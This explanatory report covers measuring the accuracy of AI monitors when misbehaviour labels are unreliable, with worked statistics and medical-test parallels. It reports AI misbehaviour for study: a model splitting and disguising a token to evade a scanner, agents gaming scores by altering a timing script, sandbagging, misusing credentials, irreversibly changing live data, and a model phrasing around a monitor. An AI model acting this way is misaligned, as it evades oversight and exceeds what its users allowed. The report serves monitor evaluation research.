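# Measuring the accuracy of AI monitors when labels of misbehaviour are unreliable

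## AI monitors and the arithmetic of test accuracy

An AI monitor is an automated system, usually a language model, that reads the actions or reasoning of another AI system and flags suspected misbehaviour. The monitored systems are mostly agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and fetch web pages on a person's behalf, sometimes for hours. Misbehaviour here covers a range of actions, such as deleting files that nobody asked the agent to delete or working around a security control. Nobody can read everything these agents do, so the companies that build them rely on monitors and need to know how often the monitors are wrong. This is hard to measure because an evaluator has to know which cases were misbehaviour, and that information is usually incomplete and sometimes wrong.

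### Where monitors sit

Some monitors judge an action before it runs. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a monitor, rather than the user, decides whether to approve each risky command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. When the monitor blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed, so a false alarm tends to lead to just one retry. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

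A monitor that judges one command at a time can miss a plan spread over many. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a scanner blocked one of the company's internal models after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rebuilt the token at runtime. After incidents like this, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it unfolds and can pause the session. The user then checks the alarm and, if it was false, lets the work continue.

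The unit a monitor judges, called a case, differs between systems, so error rates for different units cannot be compared directly. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands. If those errors are independent, a harmless session with 200 judged commands has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

Other monitors work after the fact. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how AI companies watch the agents they use internally. Monitors review transcripts, and human reviewers examine the flagged ones and decide what to do. The two arrangements can also be combined with other tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation,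 followed by a human response.

### Why users need the miss rate

False alarms come to light by themselves. A command fails, a session stops, or a reviewer opens a transcript and finds nothing wrong. A miss leaves no such trace unless the damage surfaces later. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model monitors, defines the miss rate as the number of misses divided by the number of misbehaving cases, and pairs it with the false alarm rate, because too many false alarms trigger needless interventions and swamp the people who check them. The practical use of such figures is plain enough. As METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) points out, they could inform how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs before anyone can use it safely. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

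Whether to use a monitor can depend on its miss rate, as auto mode shows. Its full pipeline missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. Anthropic judged this a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, and arguably a regression for people who carefully approved every command. Few people seem to be that careful. In a later experiment that Anthropic reported, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is very large.

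Developers also use monitors to learn how often their models misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the company's methods. A count of caught incidents is of little use for this without a miss rate. Four hundred confirmed incidents could mean that there were 500 and the monitor caught 80% of them, or that there were 4,000 and it caught 10%.

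A monitor's miss rate is hard to measure reliably for two reasons. First, the reference labels that evaluators treat as the truth may be wrong. They come from people or other models, whose judgements can differ on, say, whether a user who asked an agent to "clean up the PR" had authorised it to overwrite a branch's history. Second, most cases may have no label, since reviewers often look only at what the monitor flagged. Current practice has not solved either problem. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found that validated methods were still at an early stage, and they listed the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

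### The two-by-two table

Suppose an AI deployment produces 100,000 transcripts, and we know which 500 contain misbehaviour. The monitor flags 80% of those 500 and passes 99% of the harmless ones.

| | Misbehaviour | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 400 hits | 995 false alarms | 1,395 |
| Not flagged | 100 misses | 98,505 correct passes | 98,605 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

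All the usual measures of accuracy come from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases that are misbehaviour | 500 / 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | Share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags | 400 / 500 | 80% |
| Miss rate | One minus sensitivity | 100 / 500 | 20% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless cases that the monitor passes | 98,505 / 99,500 | 99% |
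| False alarm rate | One minus specificity | 995 / 99,500 | 1% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flags that are true | 400 / 1,395 | 28.7% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of passes that are truly harmless | 98,505 / 98,605 | 99.9% |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.80 + 0.99 − 1 | 0.79 |

Machine-learning papers often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". Sensitivity and specificity are calculated within the table's columns. Sensitivity is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes. The predictive values are calculated within the rows, as the shares of flags and passes that are correct. In a real deployment, the operator sees only the row totals, here 1,395 flags and 98,605 passes, and has to learn from labels how many cases in each row are misbehaviour.

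Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a monitor when misbehaviour is rare. This monitor gets 98.9% of its verdicts right, but one that never flagged anything would get 99.5% right while catching no misbehaviour.

### Why most of the flags are false

Only 29% of the flags in the example point to real misbehaviour, because harmless transcripts are so much more common than harmful ones. The monitor wrongly flags only 1% of the 99,500 harmless transcripts, but that makes 995 false alarms, compared with 400 correct flags from catching 80% of the 500 transcripts that contain misbehaviour.

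The same result follows from odds. Before the monitor reads a transcript, the odds that it contains misbehaviour are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, which here is 0.80 / 0.01 = 80. The new odds are 80 to 199, or 80 chances in 279, which is 28.7%. With p for prevalence, the general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)).

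If a tenth of the transcripts contained misbehaviour, the same monitor would produce 8,000 hits and 900 false alarms, so 90% of its flags would be true. At the original prevalence, better sensitivity would increase the share of true flags only slightly. Even if the monitor caught all 500 cases, only 33% of its flags would be true. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with sensitivity unchanged, would raise the share to 80%.

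Because misbehaviour is rare, almost all unflagged transcripts are harmless. The 100 misses are among 98,605 unflagged transcripts, or about one in every 986. Someone who read a thousand of these at random would expect to find one miss, and could easily find none. The monitor therefore has a negative predictive value of 99.9% even though it misses a fifth of all misbehaviour.

### What Youden's J measures

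Youden's J is the share of misbehaving cases that a monitor flags minus the share of harmless cases that it flags. A perfect monitor has a J of one. A monitor that flags 30% of transcripts at random has a sensitivity of 30%, a specificity of 70% and a J of zero. J is negative when a monitor flags a larger share of harmless cases than of misbehaving ones.

J also governs how much the number of flags reveals about prevalence. Adding hits to false alarms and rearranging gives

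share of cases flagged = false alarm rate + J × p.

In the example, the flag rate is 0.01 + 0.79 × 0.005 = 0.01395, which gives the 1,395 flags. A thousand of them would have appeared even if no agent had misbehaved. When J is close to zero, the flag count barely changes with the amount of misbehaviour, so nobody can work out the amount of misbehaviour from the flag count.

J can mislead when used to choose between monitors, because it gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. Anthropic published error rates for two versions of auto mode's monitor, the fast filter alone and the full pipeline. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, for a J of about 0.85. The full pipeline missed 17% and wrongly blocked 0.4%, for a J of about 0.83, so the filter alone scores slightly better. On the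 invented 100,000 transcripts, however, the filter would produce 467 hits and about 8,460 false alarms, while the pipeline would produce 415 hits and about 400 false alarms. Most operators would accept 52 fewer hits to avoid about 8,000 false alarms, though an operator whose agents could do something catastrophic might not.

Sensitivity is less fixed than the table suggests. The pipeline that missed 17% of the real dangerous actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificially generated attempts to send data out. Sensitivity is an average over the kinds of misbehaviour in the sample, so it changes when the mix changes, even if the monitor stays the same. The real sample was also small, with only 52 dangerous actions. The pipeline missed about nine of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of about 9% to 30%, without accounting for possible errors in the labels.

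### Conditional independence

Several methods for coping with unreliable labels depend on how the errors of two detectors are related. A detector is anything that gives a verdict, such as a monitor or a human reviewer. Two detectors are conditionally independent if, among cases with the same true status, knowing whether one detector erred does not help predict whether the other did.

The example can include a second detector with a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If the two detectors are conditionally independent given whether a transcript contains misbehaviour, the probability that both flag it is the product of their individual rates. Among the 500 transcripts that contain misbehaviour, both flag 240 (0.80 × 0.60 × 500), the monitor alone flags 160, the second detector alone flags 60, and both miss 40. Among the 99,500 harmless transcripts, both flag about 20.

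The verdicts of the monitor and the second detector are still correlated across the whole set. The second detector flags 2.3% of all transcripts but 19% of those that the monitor flagged. This correlation arises entirely because both detectors respond to misbehaviour, so it does not violate conditional independence. The assumption fails only if the verdicts are still correlated among transcripts with misbehaviour or among those without it.

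The auto mode experiment lets us check conditional independence on real verdicts. Every substituted command was dangerous, so true status did not vary. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the human tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The totals therefore imply that 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 by neither, whereas conditional independence would predict about 127 and 100. Those differences are modest, but the dependence looks larger when expressed as refusal rates, since testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed. Some commands were probably more obviously dangerous than others, which would make both the testers and auto mode more likely to stop them.

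### The medical parallel

Medicine has faced the same difficulties for decades. Researchers estimate the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of the best available test, the reference standard, in the same patients. A reference standard that never errs is a gold standard, and comparison with it gives unbiased estimates for the new test. Reference standards often do err, however, and then some of the apparent errors of the new test are actually errors in the reference standard.

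Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a gold standard for every patient. They distinguish two biases. Reference standard bias comes from a reference test that misclassifies patients, and verification bias can arise when only some patients have the reference test because it is expensive or invasive, or because they refuse it. The review found 51 statistical methods for dealing with unverified patients, seven that correct for a reference with known error rates, and four that combine several imperfect references. Clinicians have made limited use of many of these methods, which the reviewers attribute to the methods' complexity or to a disconnection between the people who devise them and the people who run clinical studies.

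The same mathematics applies to monitors, but its assumptions need rechecking, if only because a model, unlike a tumour, may change what it does to avoid detection. OpenAI's model did something close to this when it split the token. Six kinds of study can provide evidence about a monitor's accuracy: comparisons with one fallible set of labels, comparisons with several sets combined or rechecked, statistical models that infer error rates from agreement between detectors, audits of flagged cases, wider audits by fallible reviewers, and tests against planted misbehaviour or employees' own reports.

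## How labels of AI misbehaviour are made and where they fail

Evaluators can label transcripts without having a person or model read them. They may use a fixed rule that looks for something specific, such as an edited test file, or infer the label from how the transcript was produced, for instance because someone had told the agent to misbehave. *AutoMonitor-Bench* aims to address the lack of datasets with reliable labels, which it names as the key challenge in measuring monitors. But part of the benchmark uses pairs of responses to harmful requests from an older dataset, and treats people's preferences between them as a rough substitute for labels of misbehaviour and harmless behaviour. A preference only ranks two responses, so some responses labelled as misbehaviour may just be the worse of two acceptable answers.

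Labels can fail because a reviewer misses or misreads what happened, or because a model produced them that resembles the monitor and makes the same mistakes. People can also agree on every event in a transcript and still disagree about whether the AI misbehaved, because the definition of misbehaviour can be unsettled.

### How METR labelled its MALT dataset

METR built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) because it was already using monitors in its evaluations and had no ground truth for checking them. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 software and research tasks. METR was mainly interested in reward hacking (exploiting a task or its scoring instead of doing the work) and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

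| Group | Transcripts | Source of the label |
|---|---:|---|
| Natural examples of a listed behaviour | 171 | METR searched existing runs, and people reviewed each find |
| Prompted examples | 1,505 | METR told the agent to behave this way, and people reviewed the result |
| Reviewed harmless runs | 1,014 | People read each run and found nothing wrong |
| Presumed harmless runs | 8,229 | No thorough check by a person |

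The natural examples include 103 cases of reward hacking. METR found these through unusual scores, searches for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and some automated classification. These methods favour misbehaviour that produces an odd score or a telltale word, so subtle cases are probably missing. METR also warns against treating the share of positive labels as an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

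About 90% of the positive examples are prompted. METR instructed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them or imitate a weaker model without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have revealed the behaviour to any monitor, so METR had another model edit the mentions out. In one transcript, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR checked a hundred runs and found no faulty edits, but the edited text still presents an instruction as a motive, which affects what "sabotage" means here.

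Judging from the reviewed set, METR expects about 6% of the labels to be wrong in the 8,229 runs that nobody reviewed thoroughly. That is about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of natural examples in the whole dataset. If a good monitor flagged those transcripts, an evaluator would count its correct flags as false alarms. METR therefore tested monitors only on the reviewed runs. At a threshold that raised an alarm on 5% of harmless runs, the best monitors flagged 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure depends almost entirely on prompted runs.

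Runs can contain violations even when nobody asked for any. Researchers generated 550 supposedly harmless runs as controls for MonitoringBench, a benchmark of attacks by coding agents, and screened them with a model, which flagged 12 as highly suspicious. In nine of these, the agent had read a sensitive database key from the machine's configuration and then, for example, embedded it in its solution or used it where the task needed no credentials. In the other three, the agent had installed software from unauthorised addresses. The researchers replaced all 12 runs before releasing the set. Without the screening, a monitor that caught all 12 would have had a measured false alarm rate of at least 2.2%.

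### Reviewers who miss or misread events

Agent transcripts are long and full of code, and a single line can decide the label. In one MALT run, METR asked an agent to make some code run faster. The agent instead altered the scoring script's clock so that elapsed time looked a thousand times shorter. OpenAI's o4-mini, which METR was testing as a monitor, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A model can make the same kind of mistake when it is used as a labeller. People also miss obvious dangers. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

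Having two people label the same transcripts can reveal reviewer error. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, did this for 53 conversations. The two annotators gave the same yes-or-no answers 68% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, was only 0.27. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. Each annotator also agreed with the study's automatic scorer more often than with the other annotator. If all their errors were unrelated, this would mean that the scorer made fewer mistakes than a typical annotator and was the better reference. The sample is small, though, and the annotators may have disagreed about definitions, such as what counts as coercion, rather than about what the agents wrote.

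High agreement can also mislead when the reviewer sees the automatic labels or when one answer is much more common than the other. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared automatic detectors with the judgement of one of its authors, who reviewed 90 transcripts. The reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 transcripts, confirmed all of them in one step. The paper acknowledges that this favours agreement. One detector was meant to recognise whether an agent had genuinely verified its work. The reviewer answered "no" in 75 of 81 transcripts, so a detector that always answered "no" would have matched 93% of the reviewer's labels. The actual detector's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.29.

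Reviewers can do much better than this when the question is narrow and they work blind. For *hacktrace* (2026), an outside annotator who had not seen the existing labels read 305 programming transcripts and decided whether the agent had taken a shortcut instead of solving the problem. The annotator matched the final labels 97.0% of the time (kappa 0.94). Agreement on the exact kind of shortcut was lower, at 78.5%, mostly because neighbouring categories were hard to tell apart. The annotator used a language model to help read the code, so the check was not fully independent of models.

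A fixed labelling rule can also mislabel a transcript, usually because it takes too little of the transcript into account. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A visitor to a church asks its AI assistant whether the staff are aware of any rodents in the building. The staff are, and the assistant admits it, but it invents reassuring details about where the animals are and who is dealing with them. MASK's rule compares the response only with the statement that the staff know about the rodents, so it labels the response honest. A model given the full transcript labelled it deceptive. Smith and colleagues checked such disagreements by hand and often agreed with the model.

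### Labels from models that resemble the monitor

Treating the better-informed model's labels as the truth would give that model a score of 100% by definition, as Smith and colleagues point out. The same problem arises in a weaker form whenever one language model provides the labels for testing another.

In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research used an editing model to insert failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions, producing 2,904 transcripts. Sixteen models acted as monitors and scored the severity of the failure in each transcript from 1 to 10. They were told which kind of failure to look for, but not what the editing model had inserted or where.

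Researchers who insert a failure into a transcript know that it is there, but not exactly how severe it is. Apollo therefore built a more elaborate pipeline in which several models, with full knowledge of the insertion, scored each transcript for severity, then reviewed and corrected the scores. A labeller who knows where the failure is is very unlikely to overlook it. Apollo adjusted the pipeline until its severity scores matched the researchers' judgement in 99 of 100 transcripts that they reviewed by hand. This is encouraging, but tuning a pipeline to match a set of judgements tends to inflate its agreement with them. Even in a fresh random sample, one mismatch in 100 would be compatible with a true mismatch rate of about 5%.

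Apollo calls the circularity of this setup its most important caveat, because a monitor does well by agreeing with the pipeline, whether or not the pipeline is right. Apollo measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which equals one when two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the reference, at 0.90, but it agreed more closely with another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, at 0.93.

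There are at least two explanations for this. One is that Sonnet 5 tracks true severity slightly better than the reference does, which would make the reference a poor standard for judging the best monitors. This follows if the errors of the two models and the pipeline are all unrelated, because the correlation between any two sets of scores would then be roughly the product of their correlations with true severity. Another is that the two models share mistakes, as models from the same developer often do. We can't tell from the two correlations alone which explanation is right.

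*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI labellers are lenient towards models from their own family. The agents worked on machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, labelled the runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. The agents included models from both families, but neither labeller was significantly more lenient towards its own. A third labeller, from a family not among the agents, agreed with the other two on 93.5% and 96.4% of runs. This is fairly good evidence against favouritism, but weak evidence against mistakes that all language models tend to make. Hidden-data scores fell much further in the runs labelled as hacking, but the labellers had seen those scores, so Prasad and colleagues treat the pattern as a check on coherence and not as independent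 validation.

### When the category is unsettled

One of Apollo's transcripts shows a different kind of disagreement. The user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent ran a full production pipeline, changing live data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8, and Apollo thought 7 was also defensible. Seven of the monitors gave scores between 2 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, because the fix was correct and the system was internal. The disagreement was about how much a harmless outcome should excuse, so reading the transcript again would not resolve it.

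The problem is worse for categories that depend on what an agent intended. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that a transcript alone doesn't determine whether misalignment is intentional, because that also depends on the agent. For example, one agent may fail a test of dangerous capabilities by mistake and another on purpose.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this argument about strategic deception, which they define as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. To test a detector of such deception, evaluators need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field does not yet have such examples, because labelling one requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals.

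Some apparent deception may be a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may understand that this will mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical would help to distinguish the two. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal something, or it may have acquired a habit of phrasing. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model were planning to deceive.

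Role-play also makes labels doubtful. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing a story. If it was playing a character, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone. MALT's prompted examples raise a similar doubt, because the model was following an instruction to sabotage. The editing made those transcripts more convincing to a monitor but did not change why the model acted.

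A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues explored this by telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. If Gemini then claims to be Qwen, an evaluator might label the claim a lie. The setup looks attractive for testing lie detectors because the text contains no other sign of the lie. The researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity. After MASK's role-play prompts, it almost always went back to describing itself as Google's model. After the Qwen prompt, it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the false identity without extensive questioning and convincing evidence. When the prompt instead read "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the identity once told it could stop role-playing.

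Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its answer was closer to an honest mistake than to a lie. They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, and took the "Pretend" result as evidence against this. That evidence is not decisive, because the word "pretend" implies that the model has a role to drop, and an obedient model would also have dropped it when invited to. The "lie" label looks doubtful whether a model held a mistaken belief or was merely obeying instructions.

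More experiments might settle some of these cases, but possibly not all. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something we attribute to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour. Different combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which combination is correct.

### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and judged that each could help but none was sufficient. One is to look for statements that a model knows to be false, which are easier to elicit than strategic deception. But researchers must still establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line in a role-play counts as such a statement. Another is to train a known false belief into a model. That training sometimes fails, and checking whether it worked requires the same uncertain methods of judging what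 a model believes.

Studying agents in realistic tasks is more promising, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But realistic behaviour usually has more possible innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. Smith and colleagues do not rule out that detectors built on simple deception will also work on strategic deception, but nobody could demonstrate this without examples of strategic deception.

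The remaining workaround takes labels from a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought. When a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is generally clear. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing out a plan. But deception that the reasoning does not mention is labelled "harmless". A monitor that recognises only openly deceptive phrases would therefore score as well as one that could detect unspoken deception. The method would become less reliable if future models learned to leave their intentions out of their written reasoning.

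An appendix to the paper proposes a way to test lie detectors without labelling individual cases. Two equally able players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. In some games, however, a detector could succeed by recognising a player's role without recognising lies.

These difficulties mainly affect categories defined by intent. A reviewer can see that an agent deleted a directory without knowing what it believed, and the high agreement in *hacktrace* shows that reviewers can apply a category based on actions consistently. But someone still has to decide what such a category includes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts any attempted exploit as misbehaviour, whether or not it raised the score, and also reports results with only successful exploits as positives. MALT labels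 attempts too, and METR admits that what counts as an attempt can be open to interpretation.

Other unclear boundaries between acceptable behaviour and misbehaviour appear only in unusual cases. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, included a problem with an incorrect test. Many model judges passed solutions to this problem that the benchmark counted as hacking, and the paper calls the problem a debatable edge case. On unambiguous problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and had no known misses. In *BAITBENCH*, the two labellers disagreed most on a task whose data contained nothing to learn. Agents often read the test answers while working, but under the labelling instructions this was not hacking in itself if the final solution did not use them. One labeller found hacking in 11.7% of these runs and the other in 21.0%, with a kappa of 0.52.

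Benchmark builders can avoid such disputes by leaving out doubtful cases. For specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in a task), *AutoMonitor-Bench* counts a response only if two experts agree that the model was gaming the task, because gaming is often hard to distinguish from incompetence. This makes the labels cleaner, but the resulting miss rates apply only to clear cases, and a deployed monitor will also have to judge unclear ones.

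### What each fault means for statistics

Random reviewer error is the easiest fault to handle. If reviewers overlook a tenth of all misbehaviour, regardless of whether the monitor flagged it, an evaluator can correct for it. Blind second reviews can help estimate the share they miss. The correction becomes less reliable if reviewers and the monitor tend to make mistakes on the same transcripts.

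A monitor and a labeller may miss the same misbehaviour, especially if they are similar models, and it then appears in the data as a correct pass. More labels from the same source will narrow the confidence interval around an incorrect estimate of the miss rate. Estimating the true rate requires either labels from a different kind of source or an assumption about how strongly the monitor's and labeller's errors are related.

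A monitor has no single miss rate until the definition of misbehaviour is settled. Suppose agents attempt 100 exploits, of which 40 succeed, and a monitor flags 80 of the attempts, including 38 of the successful ones. Its miss rate is 20% if all attempts count as misbehaviour and 5% if only successes do. Under the narrower definition, the 42 flags on failed attempts are also false alarms. The two miss rates measure different things, so neither is a noisy estimate of the other and averaging them is meaningless.

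Forcing a single label on such cases can also lead evaluators to choose the wrong system. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examined the common practice of combining several people's ratings into one "gold" label, even where the criteria are ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. LLM judges chosen this way performed up to 34% worse than those chosen by alternative methods. Evaluators therefore need to settle on a definition of misbehaviour before they estimate a monitor's error rates, or report separate rates for each reasonable definition.

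## Scoring a monitor against one fallible set of labels

Once evaluators have defined misbehaviour, the simplest way to score a monitor is to have a human or model reviewer label a set of transcripts and treat those labels as the truth. This gives the monitor's apparent sensitivity and specificity, which can be far from the true values even if the reviewer rarely makes mistakes.

### How a reviewer's mistakes distort the score

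Suppose a reviewer reads all 100,000 transcripts in the earlier example, 500 of which contain misbehaviour. The reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, compared with 80% and 99% for the monitor. On average, the reviewer correctly marks 450 transcripts as misbehaviour and wrongly marks 497.5 of the 99,500 harmless ones (0.5%), so more than half of the reviewer's 947.5 positives are false.

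If the monitor's and the reviewer's errors are conditionally independent, the monitor flags 80% of the 450 correctly marked transcripts but only 1% of the 497.5 wrongly marked ones, because those are harmless.

| | Reviewer says misbehaviour | Reviewer says harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 365.0 | 1,030.0 | 1,395 |
| Not flagged | 582.5 | 98,022.5 | 98,605 |
| Total | 947.5 | 99,052.5 | 100,000 |

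The monitor appears to catch 365 of 947.5 cases, or 38.5%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. About 492 of its 582.5 apparent misses are harmless transcripts that the reviewer mislabelled as misbehaviour. Its apparent specificity is 98.96%, almost the same as the true value.

The general formulas use the reviewer's predictive values. Let v be the share of the reviewer's positives that are true (47.5% here) and w the share of the reviewer's negatives that are true (99.95%). Then

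apparent sensitivity = v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × false alarm rate

apparent specificity = w × specificity + (1 − w) × miss rate.

Adding these and subtracting one gives an apparent J equal to the true J × (v + w − 1). Independent errors therefore make an informative monitor look less informative than it is, provided the reviewer is better than chance. In the example, the true J is 0.79 and the apparent J is 0.37.

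When misbehaviour is rare, the reviewer's false positives cause nearly all the error in the monitor's measured sensitivity. If the reviewer caught every case but still had a specificity of 99.5%, the monitor's measured sensitivity would be 41%. If the reviewer missed a tenth of the cases but never marked a harmless transcript, it would be 80%, which is correct. The error is smaller when misbehaviour is more common. If a tenth of the transcripts contained misbehaviour, the original reviewer's labels would give the same monitor a measured sensitivity of 76%. A monitor can therefore score much better on a benchmark where misbehaviour is common than on ordinary transcripts, even if neither the monitor nor the reviewer has changed.

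*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated the problem for radiology, where researchers use language models to turn written scan reports into labels for testing diagnostic software. With disease in 10% of 10,000 simulated cases, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53% when the labels caught every case of disease but had a specificity of 90%. (The abstract attributes this figure to a specificity of 95%, which would actually give 69%.) With disease in 90% of cases, missed disease became the main problem, and labels that missed 10% of diseased cases made the perfect model's specificity look like 53%.

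### When the monitor and reviewer make the same mistakes

Shared errors can push the bias the other way. Suppose the 50 cases the reviewer misses are all among the monitor's 100 misses, and the reviewer's 497.5 false positives are all among the monitor's 995 false alarms. The monitor then flags 897.5 of the reviewer's 947.5 positives and looks 94.7% sensitive. If their true error rates stayed the same but their errors overlapped as little as possible, the monitor would look 36.9% sensitive.

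If the errors are independent, the result is near the bottom of this range because harmless transcripts are so numerous. Two independent detectors that each wrongly flag about one in a hundred harmless transcripts will rarely flag the same ones.

Chavoshi and colleagues illustrated the range with disease in 30% of cases, labels that were 90% sensitive and specific, and a diagnostic model that was 80% sensitive and specific. Independent errors would make the model look 68% sensitive. By the paper's definitions, the greatest possible overlap would make it look 91% sensitive and 89% specific, which is better than it really was on both measures. (The figure in the paper shows 82% and 95%, because it divides by the model's positives and negatives instead of the labels'.)

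A high score against one set of labels could mean that the monitor catches most misbehaviour, or that it overlooks the same cases as the reviewer who assigned the labels. The second explanation is more plausible if the reviewer is a model similar to the monitor, or saw the monitor's verdicts before deciding.

### Correcting for known error rates

The four cells of the table contain only three independent numbers, because they must add up to the total. But there are five unknowns: prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of both the monitor and the reviewer. If an evaluator knows the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity from another study and can assume conditional independence, only three unknowns remain, and the table is enough to solve for them.

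The solution works by removing the reviewer's expected false positives. In a group of n transcripts, D of which contain misbehaviour, a reviewer with false alarm rate f marks on average

D × sensitivity + (n − D) × f = n × f + D × J,

where J is the reviewer's own Youden's J. Subtracting n × f leaves D × J, which is proportional to the amount of misbehaviour in the group. Doing this for the flagged transcripts and then for all transcripts gives

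corrected sensitivity = (a − g × f) / (e − N × f),

where a is the number that both the monitor and the reviewer marked, g the number the monitor flagged, e the number the reviewer marked and N the total. The reviewer's J cancels. In the example, the numerator is 365 − 1,395 × 0.005 = 358 and the denominator is 947.5 − 100,000 × 0.005 = 447.5. Their ratio is 80%, the true sensitivity.

Staquet and colleagues published this correction in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) shows that it is equivalent to one Gart and Buck published in 1966, and compares it with a 1996 correction by Brenner in simulated studies of 50 to 1,000 patients. With independent errors and a prevalence of 30%, Staquet's method recovered the true values whether the reference was better or worse than the new test, although the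 paper recommends more than 200 patients if the reference is worse. Brenner's method underestimated sensitivity by more than ten percentage points and did worse overall than no correction.

The reason seems to be that the formula they print for Brenner's method has the same form as the formula for the bias, with the apparent values in place of the true ones. It therefore adds the reviewer's errors a second time, and would turn the monitor's apparent sensitivity of 38.5% into about 25%.

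The choice of correction can change a clinical decision. One study compared a cell test for precancerous anal lesions with biopsies that had an estimated sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91%. The test's estimated sensitivity was 65% without correction, 89% with Staquet's method and 50% with Brenner's. A doctor might use a negative result to rule out disease if the sensitivity was 89%, but not if it was 50%.

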